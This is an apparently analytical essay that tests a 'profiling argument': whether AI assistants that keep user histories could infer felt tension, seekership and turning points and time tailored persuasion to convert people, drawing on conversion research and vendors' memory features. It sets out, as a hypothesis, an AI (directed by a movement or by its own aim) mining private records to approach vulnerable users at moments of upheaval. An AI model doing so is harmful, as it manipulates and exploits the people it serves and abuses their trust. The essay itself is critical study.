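# Seeker profiling and timed persuasion by AI systems that know their users

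## The conversion model and the argument about AI that remembers its users

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) defines conversion as giving up one ordered view of the world for another. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since it excludes a voter who changes sides on a tax and a lukewarm churchgoer who becomes a keen one. John Lofland and Rodney Stark, two American sociologists, wanted to know why a few people abandon a view that most of their neighbours share for an obscure one that most of them look down on. They concluded that several conditions have to come together. Three of these lie in the convert's own life: a lasting and painful gap between the life a person has and the one they want (felt tension), a search for answers that has already begun (seekership), and a moment when old commitments have ended or failed (a turning point).

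AI assistants now keep records of what their users tell them, sometimes over years, and such a record may hold traces of all three conditions. Seeker profiling means inferring from the record that someone meets one or more of them. An AI that could do this could also use the result to choose what to say to that person, and when. Whether it would then convert more of the people it approached than human recruiters did depends partly on the AI and partly on how conversion works.

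### The 1965 study

The study grew out of Lofland's doctoral research on the American branch of a Korean movement. Its founder, whom the paper calls Mr. Chang, had proclaimed himself "Lord of the Second Advent" and taught that God would restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. The names are pseudonyms. In his *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* entry *Conversion*, James Richardson identifies the group as the beginnings of the Unification Church.

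A missionary, "Miss Lee", brought the doctrine to a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and gained five fully committed converts in two years. Two of the women left their husbands and children, the townspeople turned hostile, and in December 1960 the group moved to a large city on the West Coast. The group had won 15 more converts there by mid-1963 and had more than 150 adherents by the end of 1964.

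Lofland and Stark drew on participant observation inside the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, with lighter observation for another year. They also used interviews with converts, with converts' families and workmates, and with people who had taken some interest but gone no further. They counted 21 converts by mid-1963, presumably including Miss Lee. They had information on every condition in their model for 15 of the 21, and they report that all their data, complete or not, fitted the model. Most of the converts were white, Protestant and under 35, and came from small towns and the lower middle class.

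Because anyone can profess a belief, the paper separates verbal converts, who professed the doctrine and whom the core members accepted as sincere, from total converts, who acted on it. Acting on it usually meant living in the group's shared houses, paying one's wages into the common fund and spending all one's free time looking for new members. Four people never went beyond professing the doctrine, though every core member regarded them as converts.

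The seven-condition model lists what a person needs in order to convert:

1. Tension: the person has long and acutely felt a gap between life as it is and life as it ought to be.
2. Religious outlook: the person looks to religion, more than to psychiatry or politics, to explain and solve problems.
3. Seekership: the person sees himself or herself as searching for a satisfying religious system and has acted on the search.
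4. Turning point: the person meets the group when old commitments have ended or failed, or are about to.
5. Affective bond: a positive personal tie to at least one member forms, or already exists.
6. Weak outside ties: the person has no attachments outside the group that hold him or her back.
7. Intensive interaction: the person has daily contact with committed members, which turns a verbal convert into a total one.

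Lofland and Stark picture the list as a funnel. It starts with the whole population of the United States, since the group meant to convert America. Each condition narrows the pool and defines more exactly who remains, until only a handful are left. The sociologist Neil Smelser had used the same "value-added" reasoning to explain crowds and social movements. In the 1965 model, every condition appears to be necessary, and all seven together appear to be enough. The listed order is typical but can vary, because what matters is when each condition becomes active. Two workmates may have been friends for years before one starts preaching to the other, but their friendship counts in the model only from when the preaching starts.

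The paper calls the first three conditions predisposing, meaning that a person has them before meeting the group. The remaining four are situational, which the paper describes as arising from contact between the possible convert and the members. The turning point doesn't fit that description well, since a student can fail an examination or a business can fail without missionaries being involved. Lofland and Stark still class it as situational because of its timing. Tension, outlook and seekership had all lasted for some time before the converts met the group, whereas the turning point came shortly before the meeting or at about the same time.

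So dividing the conditions into predisposing and situational is different from dividing them into those that belong to the person and those the group provides. Felt tension, seekership and the turning point, called the three personal conditions here, arise whether or not a recruiter ever appears, so a record of someone's life might show them. The religious outlook also belongs to the person, but it determines which kind of movement could attract them more than whether any could. A political movement would look for a different outlook in its recruits.

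The paper calls explanations that stop at predisposition "woefully incomplete". Many people with the right background got to know members of the group but did not convert, because the situational conditions were never met.

Lofland and Stark conceded that their model might have few features that generalise beyond this one group, but offered it as a reasonable place to start. Edward Breschel writes in *Lofland, John*, another entry in the same encyclopedia, that Lofland later went further and said it was only ever an example of how to build a model for a particular movement. It still became the most cited model in conversion research, according to Richardson, although tests have found serious problems with it, especially with the predisposing conditions.

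### What AI assistants keep about their users

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Companies train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, then sell or give away the result as an assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or Meta AI. The model itself retains nothing from a conversation after it ends. It processes only the text it is given, up to a fixed limit, so an assistant that "remembers" somebody relies on a separate store of information. Software fetches whatever seems relevant from that store and adds it to the text the model processes.

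*Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google white paper (Venkatachary, 2026), describes how this works in Gemini. The model can take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but one person's emails and photographs often amount to many times that. Gemini therefore searches the user's accounts for material relevant to the request and puts a selection into the model's working memory. If the user asks for restaurants near a hotel, Gemini might retrieve the booking, the flight times and past reservations.

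A person's user history is everything such a system keeps or can look up about them, including past conversations, stored notes and linked accounts. How much it contains depends on the company and the user's settings.

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late October 2026. It does not retain every detail. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, correct it and delete it, but the summary may leave out information that still affects ChatGPT's answers. Memory can include sensitive information that the user has mentioned.

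ChatGPT also forms these memories differently now. In 2024 it mostly saved what people told it to remember. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that combines information from many conversations into an ongoing profile of the user, without being asked. The process also updates the profile as time passes. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes, in August, a note that they went.

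Other recent changes affect who starts the conversation. At the end of September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced "dots", always-on agents that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. Since 28 October, some paying users in the United States have been able to text their dot, and the dot can text first when it has news that may be relevant to them. American users can link their bank accounts to ChatGPT, and it can also explain health data that a user has connected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* suggests a scheduled morning briefing that combines past chats with information from email about travel, school, bills or appointments.

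Google's records are at least as broad. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in October, covers prompts, files, transcripts of spoken conversations, location, data from connected apps and, on phones, call and message logs. It also covers "personalised insights" that Gemini generates from a user's chats. Gemini deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. When memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise its answers. In a help page from March 2026, Google says that linking Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube gives Gemini "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". These links are off by default. Venkatachary adds that the model tries not to make unprompted assumptions about matters such as health, and that it can miss a divorce or a death in the family.

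Claude's memory is on by default for individual users and organizes what it stores by topic. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists health, ethnicity, religious beliefs and politics among the subjects that memory does not store unless the user opts in. The restriction does not cover the conversations themselves, which paying users can still ask Claude to search.

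Meta AI saves details about users when asked and also saves some unasked, though certain topics need an explicit request. As of March 2026, Meta also used a person's age, gender and activity across its other products to shape the assistant's replies. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements and posts on Facebook and Instagram, leaving out religion, health and political views, as The Decoder reported in *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*. Google, by contrast, says it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements.

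### The profiling argument

All four companies present these records as a way to give more useful answers. The profiling argument puts them to another use. It concludes that an AI with a user history would convert more people per contact than human recruiters did, and it has six premises:

1. The three personal conditions make conversion more likely.
2. Human recruiters could seldom see those conditions in advance, and depended on chance meetings.
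3. A user history shows them.
4. A tailored message, meaning one whose content fits what the sender knows of the person, persuades more than a general one.
5. The same message persuades more at a moment of upheaval than at other times.
6. The AI can supply the bonds and the long contact that conversion also needs, or can hand the person over to others who will.

"Per contact" means per approach to one person, so the claim concerns how often an approach succeeds rather than how many people the AI reaches. An AI could talk to more people than a missionary can, but so could a radio preacher, and explaining that takes no theory of conversion. The argument is the same whether a religious or political movement or a company directs the AI, or the AI pursues an aim of its own.

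Premises 1 to 3 are about finding people. The first comes from the 1965 model. The second builds on a remark at the end of the same paper, where Lofland and Stark say that the group had few if any advantages over other unusual religions in what it offered the predisposed. Its advantage was that its members "were on the scene" and could make their pitch. If recruiters reached the right people largely by luck, anyone who could identify those people beforehand would waste fewer approaches, and premise 3 is that a user history makes this possible. The comparison needs all three premises, because if recruiters were already good at spotting seekers, an AI might match them and still gain no advantage from its records.

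The next two premises concern what happens once the AI has found someone. Tailoring means fitting the message's content to the person. Timing, which premise 5 relies on, means choosing when to deliver the message based on the person's current state or circumstances. Either could succeed without the other. For example, a message can suit its reader perfectly but arrive when nothing in that reader's life is open to change.

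The argument includes Premise 6 because the conversion model is a funnel. Three of its seven conditions are personal, and the affective bond, the weak outside ties and the daily contact all come after them. On the 1965 account, an AI that found every seeker in a city and wrote to each of them well and at the right time, but offered nothing more, would leave most of them interested but unconverted, like the group's many near-converts.

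The next section defines the three personal conditions exactly, because the argument can't be tested without those definitions. The sections after it test the premises: "Whether the three conditions come before conversion" (premise 1), "How human recruiters found their converts" (premise 2), "What a stored user history can show" (premise 3), "Whether messages fitted to the person persuade more" (premise 4), "Whether the moment of approach matters" (premise 5), and "Personal bonds and long contact" (premise 6).

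## What felt tension, seekership and turning points are

Lofland and Stark based their definitions on the lives of the first people to join. Besides Miss Lee, the missionary, they describe six people. Bertha, Minnie Mae, Alice and Merwin were neighbours in Elm Knoll, a cluster of half a dozen houses in the country outside the university town. Elmer worked with Merwin at a plywood factory, and Lester was a graduate student in the city to which the group later moved.

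### Felt tension

Lofland and Stark defined felt tension subjectively so that they would not have to judge how bad anyone's circumstances really were. It depended on how acutely, and for how long, a person had felt the gap between the life they had and the one they wanted.

Merwin wanted to be rich. He had drifted in and out of architecture school and lived for a time as a recluse who brewed his own beer. Then he turned to business. He considered a housing development and a junkyard before buying a large house in town to let to students. After he furnished it, the city condemned it and he went bankrupt. Alice had left her husband for him because she thought he would be successful, and she still told the neighbours he would be a big man one day.

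Minnie Mae's hopes were more modest. She had married at 15 and had three children, and she wanted to go dancing with her husband, but he preferred fishing and television. After she fell into a trance for several hours at a tent meeting, he also discouraged her from going to church. Elmer wanted to be a scholar and an inventor. He had failed at two colleges, and Lofland and Stark call him virtually illiterate, but he collected a large library and began gathering materials for a tiny helicopter to herd cattle.

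Miss Lee, Bertha and Lester had religious ambitions. All three had visions and believed God had important work for them, and seminaries or ministers had disappointed each of them. Lester also could not accept his homosexuality.

These people had almost nothing in common except that each had wanted something for a long time without getting it. Lofland and Stark thought that an outsider would not have found the converts' circumstances especially oppressive, and that many people who never convert put up with worse. But they believed the converts felt their problems more acutely, and for longer, than most people do, though they had no comparison group to check this.

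Ordinary unhappiness usually either doesn't last long enough to count as felt tension or doesn't involve an ideal. Someone may be miserable all winter but cheer up in April, or dislike his job without ever having pictured a better life to compare it with.

Depression is also different from felt tension. Clinicians diagnose it from symptoms such as low mood, loss of interest and disturbed sleep, and a person can have all of these without any frustrated ambition. Someone with felt tension can still function well. Lester won a national fellowship for his first full year of graduate study and was very active in campus religious life while his own religious search was going badly. A person can also have both, as may have been true of Miss Lee, who had fits of depression in her early teens.

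A gap that the person doesn't notice is not felt tension either. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, studied American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan whose members chant to improve their lives and the world. Some converts said they had thought they were doing fine, and realized how bad things had been only after they started chanting. By the 1965 definition, they had no felt tension before they joined, even if they could list many problems afterwards. So an observer can't establish that someone has felt tension just by judging that their life should be painful.

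### Other outlooks and other ways out

People under tension do not necessarily turn to religion. They can put up with the problem or act on it directly, as Merwin did with his boarding house, and as Bertha and Minnie Mae might have done by divorcing their husbands. They can also keep their minds off it with work, children, television or drink. Bertha, Minnie Mae and Alice spent much of the summer of 1959 drinking beer around the local general store. Lofland and Stark suggest that in a city, with bars and strangers to meet, their lives might have turned out differently.

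What people try depends partly on where they think the trouble comes from. Lofland and Stark distinguish three outlooks. People with a psychiatric outlook see the mind as the source and working on oneself as the remedy. People with a political outlook see the source in how society is organised and the remedy in reorganising it. People with a religious outlook place both source and remedy in a realm nobody can see.

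Several people who met other conditions of the model had a psychiatric explanation for their troubles and did not convert. The group taught that spirits were at work in each person's life and that God had a plan for it. This doesn't help someone who thinks the trouble started in childhood, and that person can already take it to a therapist. Likewise, a person who blames the economy can join a political party or a union. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of the veterans' hospital, and never settled which explanation he believed. Even ministers often thought in psychiatric terms by then. When Bertha told several of them about her visions, most advised her to seek psychiatric help.

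There is less evidence about politics. Lofland and Stark describe no political activist who turned the group down. They report only that the converts knew surprisingly little about psychiatric or political explanations, which doesn't fit Merwin well, since he dabbled in left-wing writings.

Snow and Phillips found that people crossed the barrier more easily in Nichiren Shoshu. A 23-year-old woman who had considered herself a political revolutionary joined and came to believe that the real revolution took place inside people. Her outlook changed during her conversion, so the new outlook can't have been a requirement for converting. Snow and Phillips also adopted a fourth outlook, which James Richardson and a colleague had proposed. This physiological outlook covers people who try to solve their problems through the body, with drugs, alcohol, diet or exercise.

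### Seekership

The converts in the 1965 study still expected religion to explain their lives but had found the ordinary churches spiritless. They each came to think of themselves as seekers and acted accordingly, without settling on any one system of meaning.

The search could take years. One young man had tried the Baptists, Methodists, Congregationalists, Jehovah's Witnesses and Catholics, and had rejected all their dogmas because he was looking for truth. A married couple began with a spiritual growth group at their local church. They moved on to the psychic Edgar Cayce, reincarnation, the Dead Sea Scrolls, Rosicrucianism and books on meditation, and found that the more they searched, the more questions they had. Another man ended up attending one church in the morning and a fundamentalist church with quite different teachings in the evening.

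Lofland and Stark found that these seekers had only two beliefs in common, both vague. They had all believed that spirits of some kind intervene in the world, and that everything, including each human life, exists for a purpose. Most had not expected the world to end soon until they joined a group that taught it.

Later research has made seekership harder to distinguish from curiosity. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies of groups ranging from Hare Krishna to the Mormons. The seekers in these studies were seldom desperate, and many seemed simply interested in religion or the occult. Recruits to one UFO group thought of themselves as "metaphysical seekers" and were quite comfortable in the role.

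So distress can't be what separates a seeker from a curious person. A better test is whether the person is deciding what to believe. Someone curious about the Rosicrucians wants to know what they believe, while a seeker wants to know whether to believe it too. A committed Methodist who enjoys books about Buddhism is curious, having already settled on a religion. By this test, the relaxed seekers Greil and Rudy describe are seekers, though some of them may have felt no tension. Lofland and Stark did not allow for that combination, since in their account tension sets off the search.

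### Turning points

At a turning point, the converts' old commitments ended, which allowed or forced them to do something new. This also made them more aware of their problems and more eager to act on them.

The converts' usual turning points were moving, losing work and leaving education. Illness and divorce were less common, perhaps because most of the converts were young. Merwin had just lost his business. Elmer was back on his parents' farm after failing at college for the second time. Lester had left a seminary and was losing interest in graduate school, and Bertha had recently moved to a place where she knew nobody. Miss Lee, who had converted in Korea, met Mr. Chang after an illness had interrupted her academic career. The later converts included a doctoral student who had just failed the qualifying examinations and a 17-year-old who had just finished school.

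Whether an event counts as a turning point depends on how it changes a person's commitments. A promotion, a wedding or the birth of a child is easy to date, but it usually adds obligations and so may not count. Minnie Mae's turning point was a less obvious event. Her youngest child was no longer of pre-school age, and she had her days to herself for the first time in years.

Snow and Phillips object that almost any moment could count as a turning point if somebody wanted it to. Lofland and Stark say that every convert had reached a turning point or was about to, but when they go through the early members one by one, they give none for Alice. A reader could easily supply one, since she had divorced, remarried and seen her new husband go bankrupt.

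The Nichiren Shoshu converts also used the phrase "turning point" differently. They often mentioned losing a job or getting divorced, but seldom called these events turning points. They used the term for the moment when they felt fully part of the movement, which typically came after they had joined. One woman described a convention at which she sat five seats from the movement's leader and he waved in her direction. Such a moment is a stage of the conversion itself. The profiling argument depends on turning points that come before conversion, because an AI could not use later ones to bring it about.

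A turning point also has an outward part that other people can check. Greil and Rudy would trust a convert's memory of having just moved to San Francisco more than a memory of having been very tense at the time. It is harder to know whether the move opened up anything new for that person.

### Hard cases

Finishing a degree and moving home were both common turning points in the 1965 study, but whether a contented graduate who moves to another city is at a turning point depends on what the graduate has arranged there. If the graduate accepted a job there months ago, new commitments have replaced the old ones with hardly a gap between them. If nothing is arranged, the graduate is at a turning point, but has no felt tension and is not searching for anything, and is therefore a poor prospect for conversion on the 1965 model.

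Someone can be unhappy for twenty years without ever looking for a system of meaning. If the unhappiness includes a sense of how life ought to have been, this person experiences felt tension, but not seekership or a turning point. Lofland and Stark would expect many people like this, because most people under tension endure it, fix it or distract themselves from it.

A scholar who reads the scriptures of a dozen religions, attends their services and interviews their members behaves more like a seeker than most of the converts did. But the scholar wouldn't describe themselves as a seeker, because they study religious answers for work and aren't looking for one to live by. The scholar can later become a seeker, and their reading list might not change when they do.

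The last case is a person who asks about meditation for back pain. This person has a physiological outlook and is asking a medical question, though the practice comes from a religious tradition. The person is not a seeker but can still convert. Among the Nichiren Shoshu converts whom Snow and Phillips could classify, more had started from a physiological outlook than from any other. Someone may approach a group for pain relief and later accept its doctrine, in which case the search begins after contact with the group or never takes place.

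### Carol's spring

Carol is an invented user of an AI assistant. She is 38 and keeps the books for a furniture shop, and for two years she has asked the assistant about spreadsheets, recipes and her tax return. In March the shop closes and she loses her job. In April she gives up her flat and moves to a cheaper city, where she knows hardly anyone. In May she starts asking the assistant what people mean by a purpose in life and how they find one.

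She is clearly at a turning point. Her job and her old neighbourhood are gone, and nothing has taken their place.

Carol's felt tension is much less certain. Two months of worry about money and work would upset most people, but the converts' tensions had lasted much longer. Carol may have thought for ten years that bookkeeping was a waste of her life, or she may have liked the shop and want another job like it. Her questions so far don't show which is true.

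Her questions don't make her a seeker either. Asking an assistant a question at home in the evening takes far less effort than joining five denominations in turn. Carol may have begun a serious search, or she may have time on her hands and stop asking once she finds work in June. Even if she is searching, her outlook could lead her to a therapist or a campaign for workers' rights as easily as to a religion.

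So Carol meets one of the three personal conditions and might meet the other two. The order of events is also unusual for the 1965 model, because her questions began only after her turning point.

### Rambo's crisis and quest, and the "cognitive opening"

Carol's order is consistent with the model of Lewis Rambo, who studies religion and psychology. In *Conversion: Toward a Holistic Model of Religious Change* (1989), he describes conversion as a series of stages that people may go through in different orders and return to. Two of these stages, crisis and quest, largely overlap with the three personal conditions.

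Rambo uses "crisis" for something that can be mild or severe, brief or long, and caused by something inside or outside the person. The term therefore covers both Merwin's years of frustrated ambition and the week his boarding house failed. Rambo uses "quest" for the way people respond to a crisis, or approach life in general, whether actively or passively. Quest includes seekership and what he calls structural availability, which is how free a person is to leave existing commitments for new ones. That freedom is half of what Lofland and Stark mean by a turning point.

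Some evidence supports distinguishing long-standing tension from sudden upheaval. In *Seeing Conversion Whole*, Kahn and Greene (2004) gave a questionnaire based on Rambo's later work to 110 adults who described themselves as converts. Factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, separated the questions about crisis. Questions about unhappy childhoods, difficult parents and low self-esteem formed one group, while those about illness, near-death experiences and other outside crises formed another. Questions about openness to religious doubt formed a third, and the groups hardly overlapped.

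The match with the 1965 conditions is loose. A near-death experience does not necessarily end any commitments, and many of the questions about doubt concerned what people believed when surveyed, often years after they converted. All the answers about earlier troubles were recollections. But the results suggest that a single notion of "crisis" would group together things that affect different people.

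Rambo also holds that a recruiter can cause a crisis. A powerful sermon, for example, may convince listeners that they are sinners and start them searching for salvation. Lofland and Stark, by contrast, treated tension as something people already had, and the profiling argument likewise depends on the three conditions already being present.

Research on radicalization has a similar idea. Quintan Wiktorowicz's 2005 book *Radical Islam Rising*, a study of the militant Islamist group al-Muhajiroun in London, describes a person's path into the group as starting with a "cognitive opening", an experience that shakes confidence in beliefs the person had taken for granted. Discrimination, an economic crisis, political repression or the group's own outreach can cause one, according to Christine Fair's 2007 review of the book. A search for religious answers may follow. A cognitive opening is closest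 to a turning point, but it involves losing confidence in a belief, whereas a turning point involves the end of a job, a course of study or some other commitment. Carol, for example, could lose her job without doubting anything she believed.

Wiktorowicz also surveyed 104 Muslims in London for comparison, though he did not claim they were a representative sample. Godfrey (2016) reports in *How Minds Are Opened to Extremist Views* that most of those who had not joined al-Muhajiroun had also been through a cognitive opening, most often a death in the family, which had led them to examine their faith more deeply. Fair notes that, unlike the activists, they had been firmly grounded in their religion before the opening. She adds that openings recur, and that members of al-Muhajiroun sometimes left after a new one raised questions that the group's ideology could not answer.

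## Whether the three conditions come before conversion

Premise 1 is that felt tension, seekership and turning points make conversion more likely. Lofland and Stark found all three in the converts they studied, but they did not know how common the conditions were among similar people who never converted. In Wiktorowicz's London survey, most of those who had stayed out of al-Muhajiroun had also been through a cognitive opening. If a sign is equally common in both groups, a recruiter can't use it to decide whom to approach.

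Much of the later research has another weakness. Researchers usually met converts after their conversion and asked them to recall their lives before it.

### What 504 converts wrote

Snow and Phillips quantified the 1965 conditions. David Snow spent a year and a half inside Nichiren Shoshu as a nominal convert. He attended meetings an average of three nights a week, took members' phone calls at all hours, recruited with them and gave a testimony when called on. Not all of the members knew he was studying them. He and Cynthia Phillips also drew a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, six for each month from 1966 to 1974, except for two years they could not obtain.

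In 69% of the testimonies, the writer recalled a "spiritual" problem from before joining, such as meaninglessness, lack of direction or a feeling of powerlessness. About half recalled a problem of character, such as drinking, drugs or a bad temper, and nearly as many recalled trouble with a spouse, parents or other people. Another 43% recalled trouble with money, work or school, and 30% recalled poor health. On average, each writer recalled 3.13 problems.

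These people's problems were also common among American adults in general. Snow and Phillips cite a 1957 University of Michigan survey that asked 2,460 American adults about their mental health. About 41% of those asked had had marital problems, 75% had had trouble raising their children, 29% had problems at work and 35% admitted to shortcomings of personality. About 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown.

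The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. The survey covered problems people had experienced at any time, while the converts were describing life shortly before they joined. The converts' categories were also broader, since "material" problems included debt and failing at school as well as work. And the survey figures include nothing like the sense of meaninglessness that most of the converts mentioned, which is closest to what Lofland and Stark meant by tension. So the comparison shows that having problems is common, but not whether the converts had felt theirs more acutely or for longer, as Lofland and Stark believed.

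Snow and Phillips used 330 of the testimonies to study seekership and turning points, because the other 174 lacked information on the writer's outlook, possible turning points or route into the movement. Only 22% of the 330 had called themselves religious searchers or had looked to God or unseen forces to solve their problems. Snow and Phillips concluded that most converts had not been seekers. John Lofland had come to a similar view by 1978, when he wrote that people with no earlier interest in religion had been joining such movements in noticeable numbers since the late 1960s.

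However, the 22% figure may be too low. Each person was counted under only one outlook, so a hippie who had tried several religions might have been placed in the "mixed" category with the drifters and street people. A person telling a newspaper how chanting ended their drug habit also had no particular reason to mention an earlier interest in the Rosicrucians. Greil and Rudy suspect that Snow and Phillips found little seekership partly because they did not look very hard for it.

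Turning points were much more common. Of the 330 people, 72% mentioned an event that might qualify. The most common was unemployment (16%), then divorce or separation (14%), military service or the draft (12%), dropping out of school (11%) and time in an institution (10%). The remaining 32 people had come close to death or had attempted or considered suicide. These experiences don't necessarily end a commitment, and without them the figure falls to 62%.

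Snow and Phillips also give a higher figure of roughly 93%. They get this by adding the 21% who were hippies or wanderers when they met the movement. That total is right only if none of these people had also lost a job or left school, so the share among the 330 could be anywhere from 72% to 93%. In the whole sample of 504, the share with a datable event could be as low as 47%, if none of the 174 people left out had one.

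### How converts retell their past

Snow and Phillips doubted even the high figures, mainly because a convert learns a new way of explaining life and then applies it to the years before conversion. Nichiren Shoshu taught that people's present circumstances come largely from their own past actions. One young woman had always blamed her roommate for their quarrels, but after she took up chanting she decided that the faults she had criticised were her own. If members learn to find problems in their past, the number of problems in a testimony partly measures how well the writer has absorbed the doctrine.

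The newspaper made this more likely because it was partly a recruiting tool, and a story about chanting is more persuasive if the writer's life was bad beforehand. The writers had been members for 20 months on average, which gave them time to hear many such stories and practise their own.

Turning points raise the same difficulty. Someone who lost a job may have thought little of it at the time and come to see it as important only later, when telling the story of how they joined the movement. Lofland himself called the idea of a turning point "troublesome" in 1978.

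The sociologist Andrew McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, takes the objection further. He draws on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who held that people make sense of their lives by arranging events into plots, which they can do only from where the story currently ends. A story also needs something to go wrong at the start. McKinnon finds that the 1965 model closely matches this structure. Felt tension is the trouble that starts the story, seekership is the quest, and the turning point is the moment when the hero sees the way out. He suspects that Lofland and Stark may have mistaken the parts of a story for the stages of conversion.

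An interviewer can unintentionally add to the effect. If a convert's account contains no early sign of interest in religion, the conversion seems to come from nowhere, and a good interviewer will keep asking until the convert offers one. McKinnon points out that the same person could tell the same life differently in a job application or a divorce petition, choosing different events and linking them to a different ending.

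Conversion stories also differ between groups. McKinnon cites James Beckford's 1978 research on Jehovah's Witnesses, whose converts described a slow, measured recognition of the truth. This matched the Witnesses' teaching about how people come to believe. Witnesses may convert more calmly than other people, but new members also learn how their group expects the story to go.

All this weakens the testimonies as evidence that converts had been under tension, but it does not show that they had been content. Snow and Phillips sometimes argue as though it did, quoting members who said they had felt fine before joining as evidence that conversion can happen without tension. But those members were also looking back, and a convert who discovers that they had been miserable without knowing it has a good conversion story too.

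Lofland and Stark were somewhat less vulnerable to errors in converts' accounts because they did not rely on those accounts alone. But settling whether the three conditions come before conversion would require evidence collected before anybody converts.

### Ten groups compared

Greil and Rudy checked each of the seven conditions against ten case studies, including the original study. They counted felt tension as present in seven groups, partly present in one and absent in two. They counted seekership as present in six and absent in four. Turning points were present in five groups, partly present in two and absent in one, and the other two studies had no evidence either way.

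They put little trust in the results for tension. In all three groups where tension was missing or patchy, it was doubtful whether people had converted. The study of Mormons recorded only that people had joined the church, with no evidence that their outlook had changed. Members of the UFO group already believed most of what it taught. At Crusade House, a fundamentalist Christian residence, some new residents changed drastically and others hardly changed, and only those who changed drastically reported high tension.

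Crusade House would be good evidence for premise 1 if the tension came before conversion. But Greil and Rudy note that people who feel they have changed a great deal may look back and see more tension in their old lives. Interviews held after conversion can't show which explanation is right.

The results for seekership depended on the type of group. Converts to groups such as Hare Krishna, which outsiders looked down on and which required members to give up their former way of life, had usually been seekers. In respectable groups whose members kept their jobs and families, converts often hadn't been seekers. Greil and Rudy attribute this difference to how people find a group. Members who still live among outsiders bring in friends and relatives who weren't looking for anything. A group that keeps to itself is harder to come across, so the people who find it tend to be already looking.

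*Religious Conversion of Adolescents* (Kox, Meeus and 't Hart, 1991) reports a smaller test, on 92 young people in the Netherlands. It found that Lofland and Stark's 1965 model gave a fairly adequate set of conditions for conversion but failed as a description of the process. The groups attracted these adolescents by offering a new perspective that freed them from their problems, and by giving them a satisfying social circle. This supports a link between troubles and conversion, but not the sequence in the model.

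### Converts compared with other people

Max Heirich's 1977 study of Catholics who had become involved in the Pentecostal movement within their church included the comparison group that Snow and Phillips lacked. According to Greil and Rudy, many of these Catholics reported high levels of tension, but so did a matched sample of people who had not become involved, and the difference was not significant. Among the older studies, this is the most direct evidence against the felt-tension condition. The evidence is limited, though, because a Catholic who takes up Pentecostal worship may change much less than someone who leaves Methodism to follow a Korean messiah.

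Ullman's *Change of Mind or Heart?* (1979) found the opposite. Converts reported a more stressful and traumatic childhood than non-converts did, and a more stressful adolescence. They were also especially likely to have grown up without their father or in conflict with him. Converts could have exaggerated how stressful their childhoods were, but they are much less likely to have misremembered whether their father was there. This is some of the better evidence that converts' troubles can be real and long-standing. It doesn't show that they felt tension as adults, however, because they might have come to terms with their childhoods long before they converted.

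Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998), in *Spiritual Conversion*, separated what had happened to people from how they had felt about it. They compared three groups of Christian students at an American university: 40 who had experienced a conversion in the previous two years, 40 who had gradually become more religious, and 50 who had not changed. The students who had changed answered questions about the six months before the change, and the others answered questions about the six months before the study.

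The groups did not differ significantly on a list of 49 recent life experiences. But the converts remembered more stress than the unchanged students, averaging 32.0 on a standard scale compared with 26.8. The students who had changed gradually scored almost as high as the converts, at 31.3. The converts were no more likely than the others to say they had wanted a radical change in their lives, which is about as close as the study came to measuring seekership.

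This result fits both accounts. Lofland and Stark would expect converts to feel worse than other people whose lives had been similar. Snow and Phillips would say that converts had changed their memory of their feelings, which is easier than inventing events. The second explanation is hard to rule out because some students were recalling a period up to two and a half years earlier, while the unchanged group was recalling the last six months.

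The students were also converts only in a loose sense. Zinnbauer and Pargament left out anyone who had changed denomination, and everyone in the study was Christian and considered themselves religious. Most of the 40 had probably become more committed to a view they already held, which Lofland and Stark would not have counted as conversion.

### Studies that followed people forward

Researchers can avoid the problem of memory by starting with people who have not yet converted. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter did this with guests at workshops run by the Unification Church, which by then was far larger than the group Lofland had joined. The workshops ran for up to 21 days, and guests took a set of tests at several points. Galanter reports in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) that 71% of the guests left after the first two days. Those who stayed felt closer to the group and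 accepted more of its teaching than those who left. In the end, 9% of the guests joined.

The remaining 20% stayed beyond the first weekend and then dropped out. They believed the teachings as much as the joiners did and felt just as close to the group. The joiners differed in having weaker personal ties outside the group, which is not one of the three personal conditions.

Galanter also compared the guests with matched people who had no connection to the church, and Greil and Rudy report that the guests scored lower on a scale of well-being. So unhappiness may be related to who comes to a workshop, while ties to other people help determine who stays. But the guests took the test after they arrived, so the workshop might already have affected how they felt.

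Hui, Cheung and colleagues started earlier still. For *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, they repeatedly surveyed Chinese people in Hong Kong and Macau over three years, recruiting them through churches, universities and Facebook advertisements. Of the 455 who were not Christians at the start, 46 described themselves as Protestants at the end, and all but two of those 46 had previously had no religion. Reporting a different religion on a survey is a far smaller change than moving into a shared house and handing over one's wages, but these people had at least changed their stated position.

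Hui and colleagues found that almost nothing they had measured at the start distinguished the future converts. Personality, values and general beliefs about how the world works did not distinguish them. When the researchers tested depression, anxiety and stress together, the future converts did not differ significantly from a matched group of 92 non-converts. Hui and colleagues concluded that anyone can become a Christian, with or without a predisposition or a triggering event.

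That is stronger than their evidence allows. With only 46 converts, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, as they acknowledge. When they looked at anxiety alone, the future converts were more anxious than the others at the start, and their anxiety then fell more sharply. One significant result among many tests could be chance, but if it is real, converts' memories of being anxious before they found their faith have some basis in fact.

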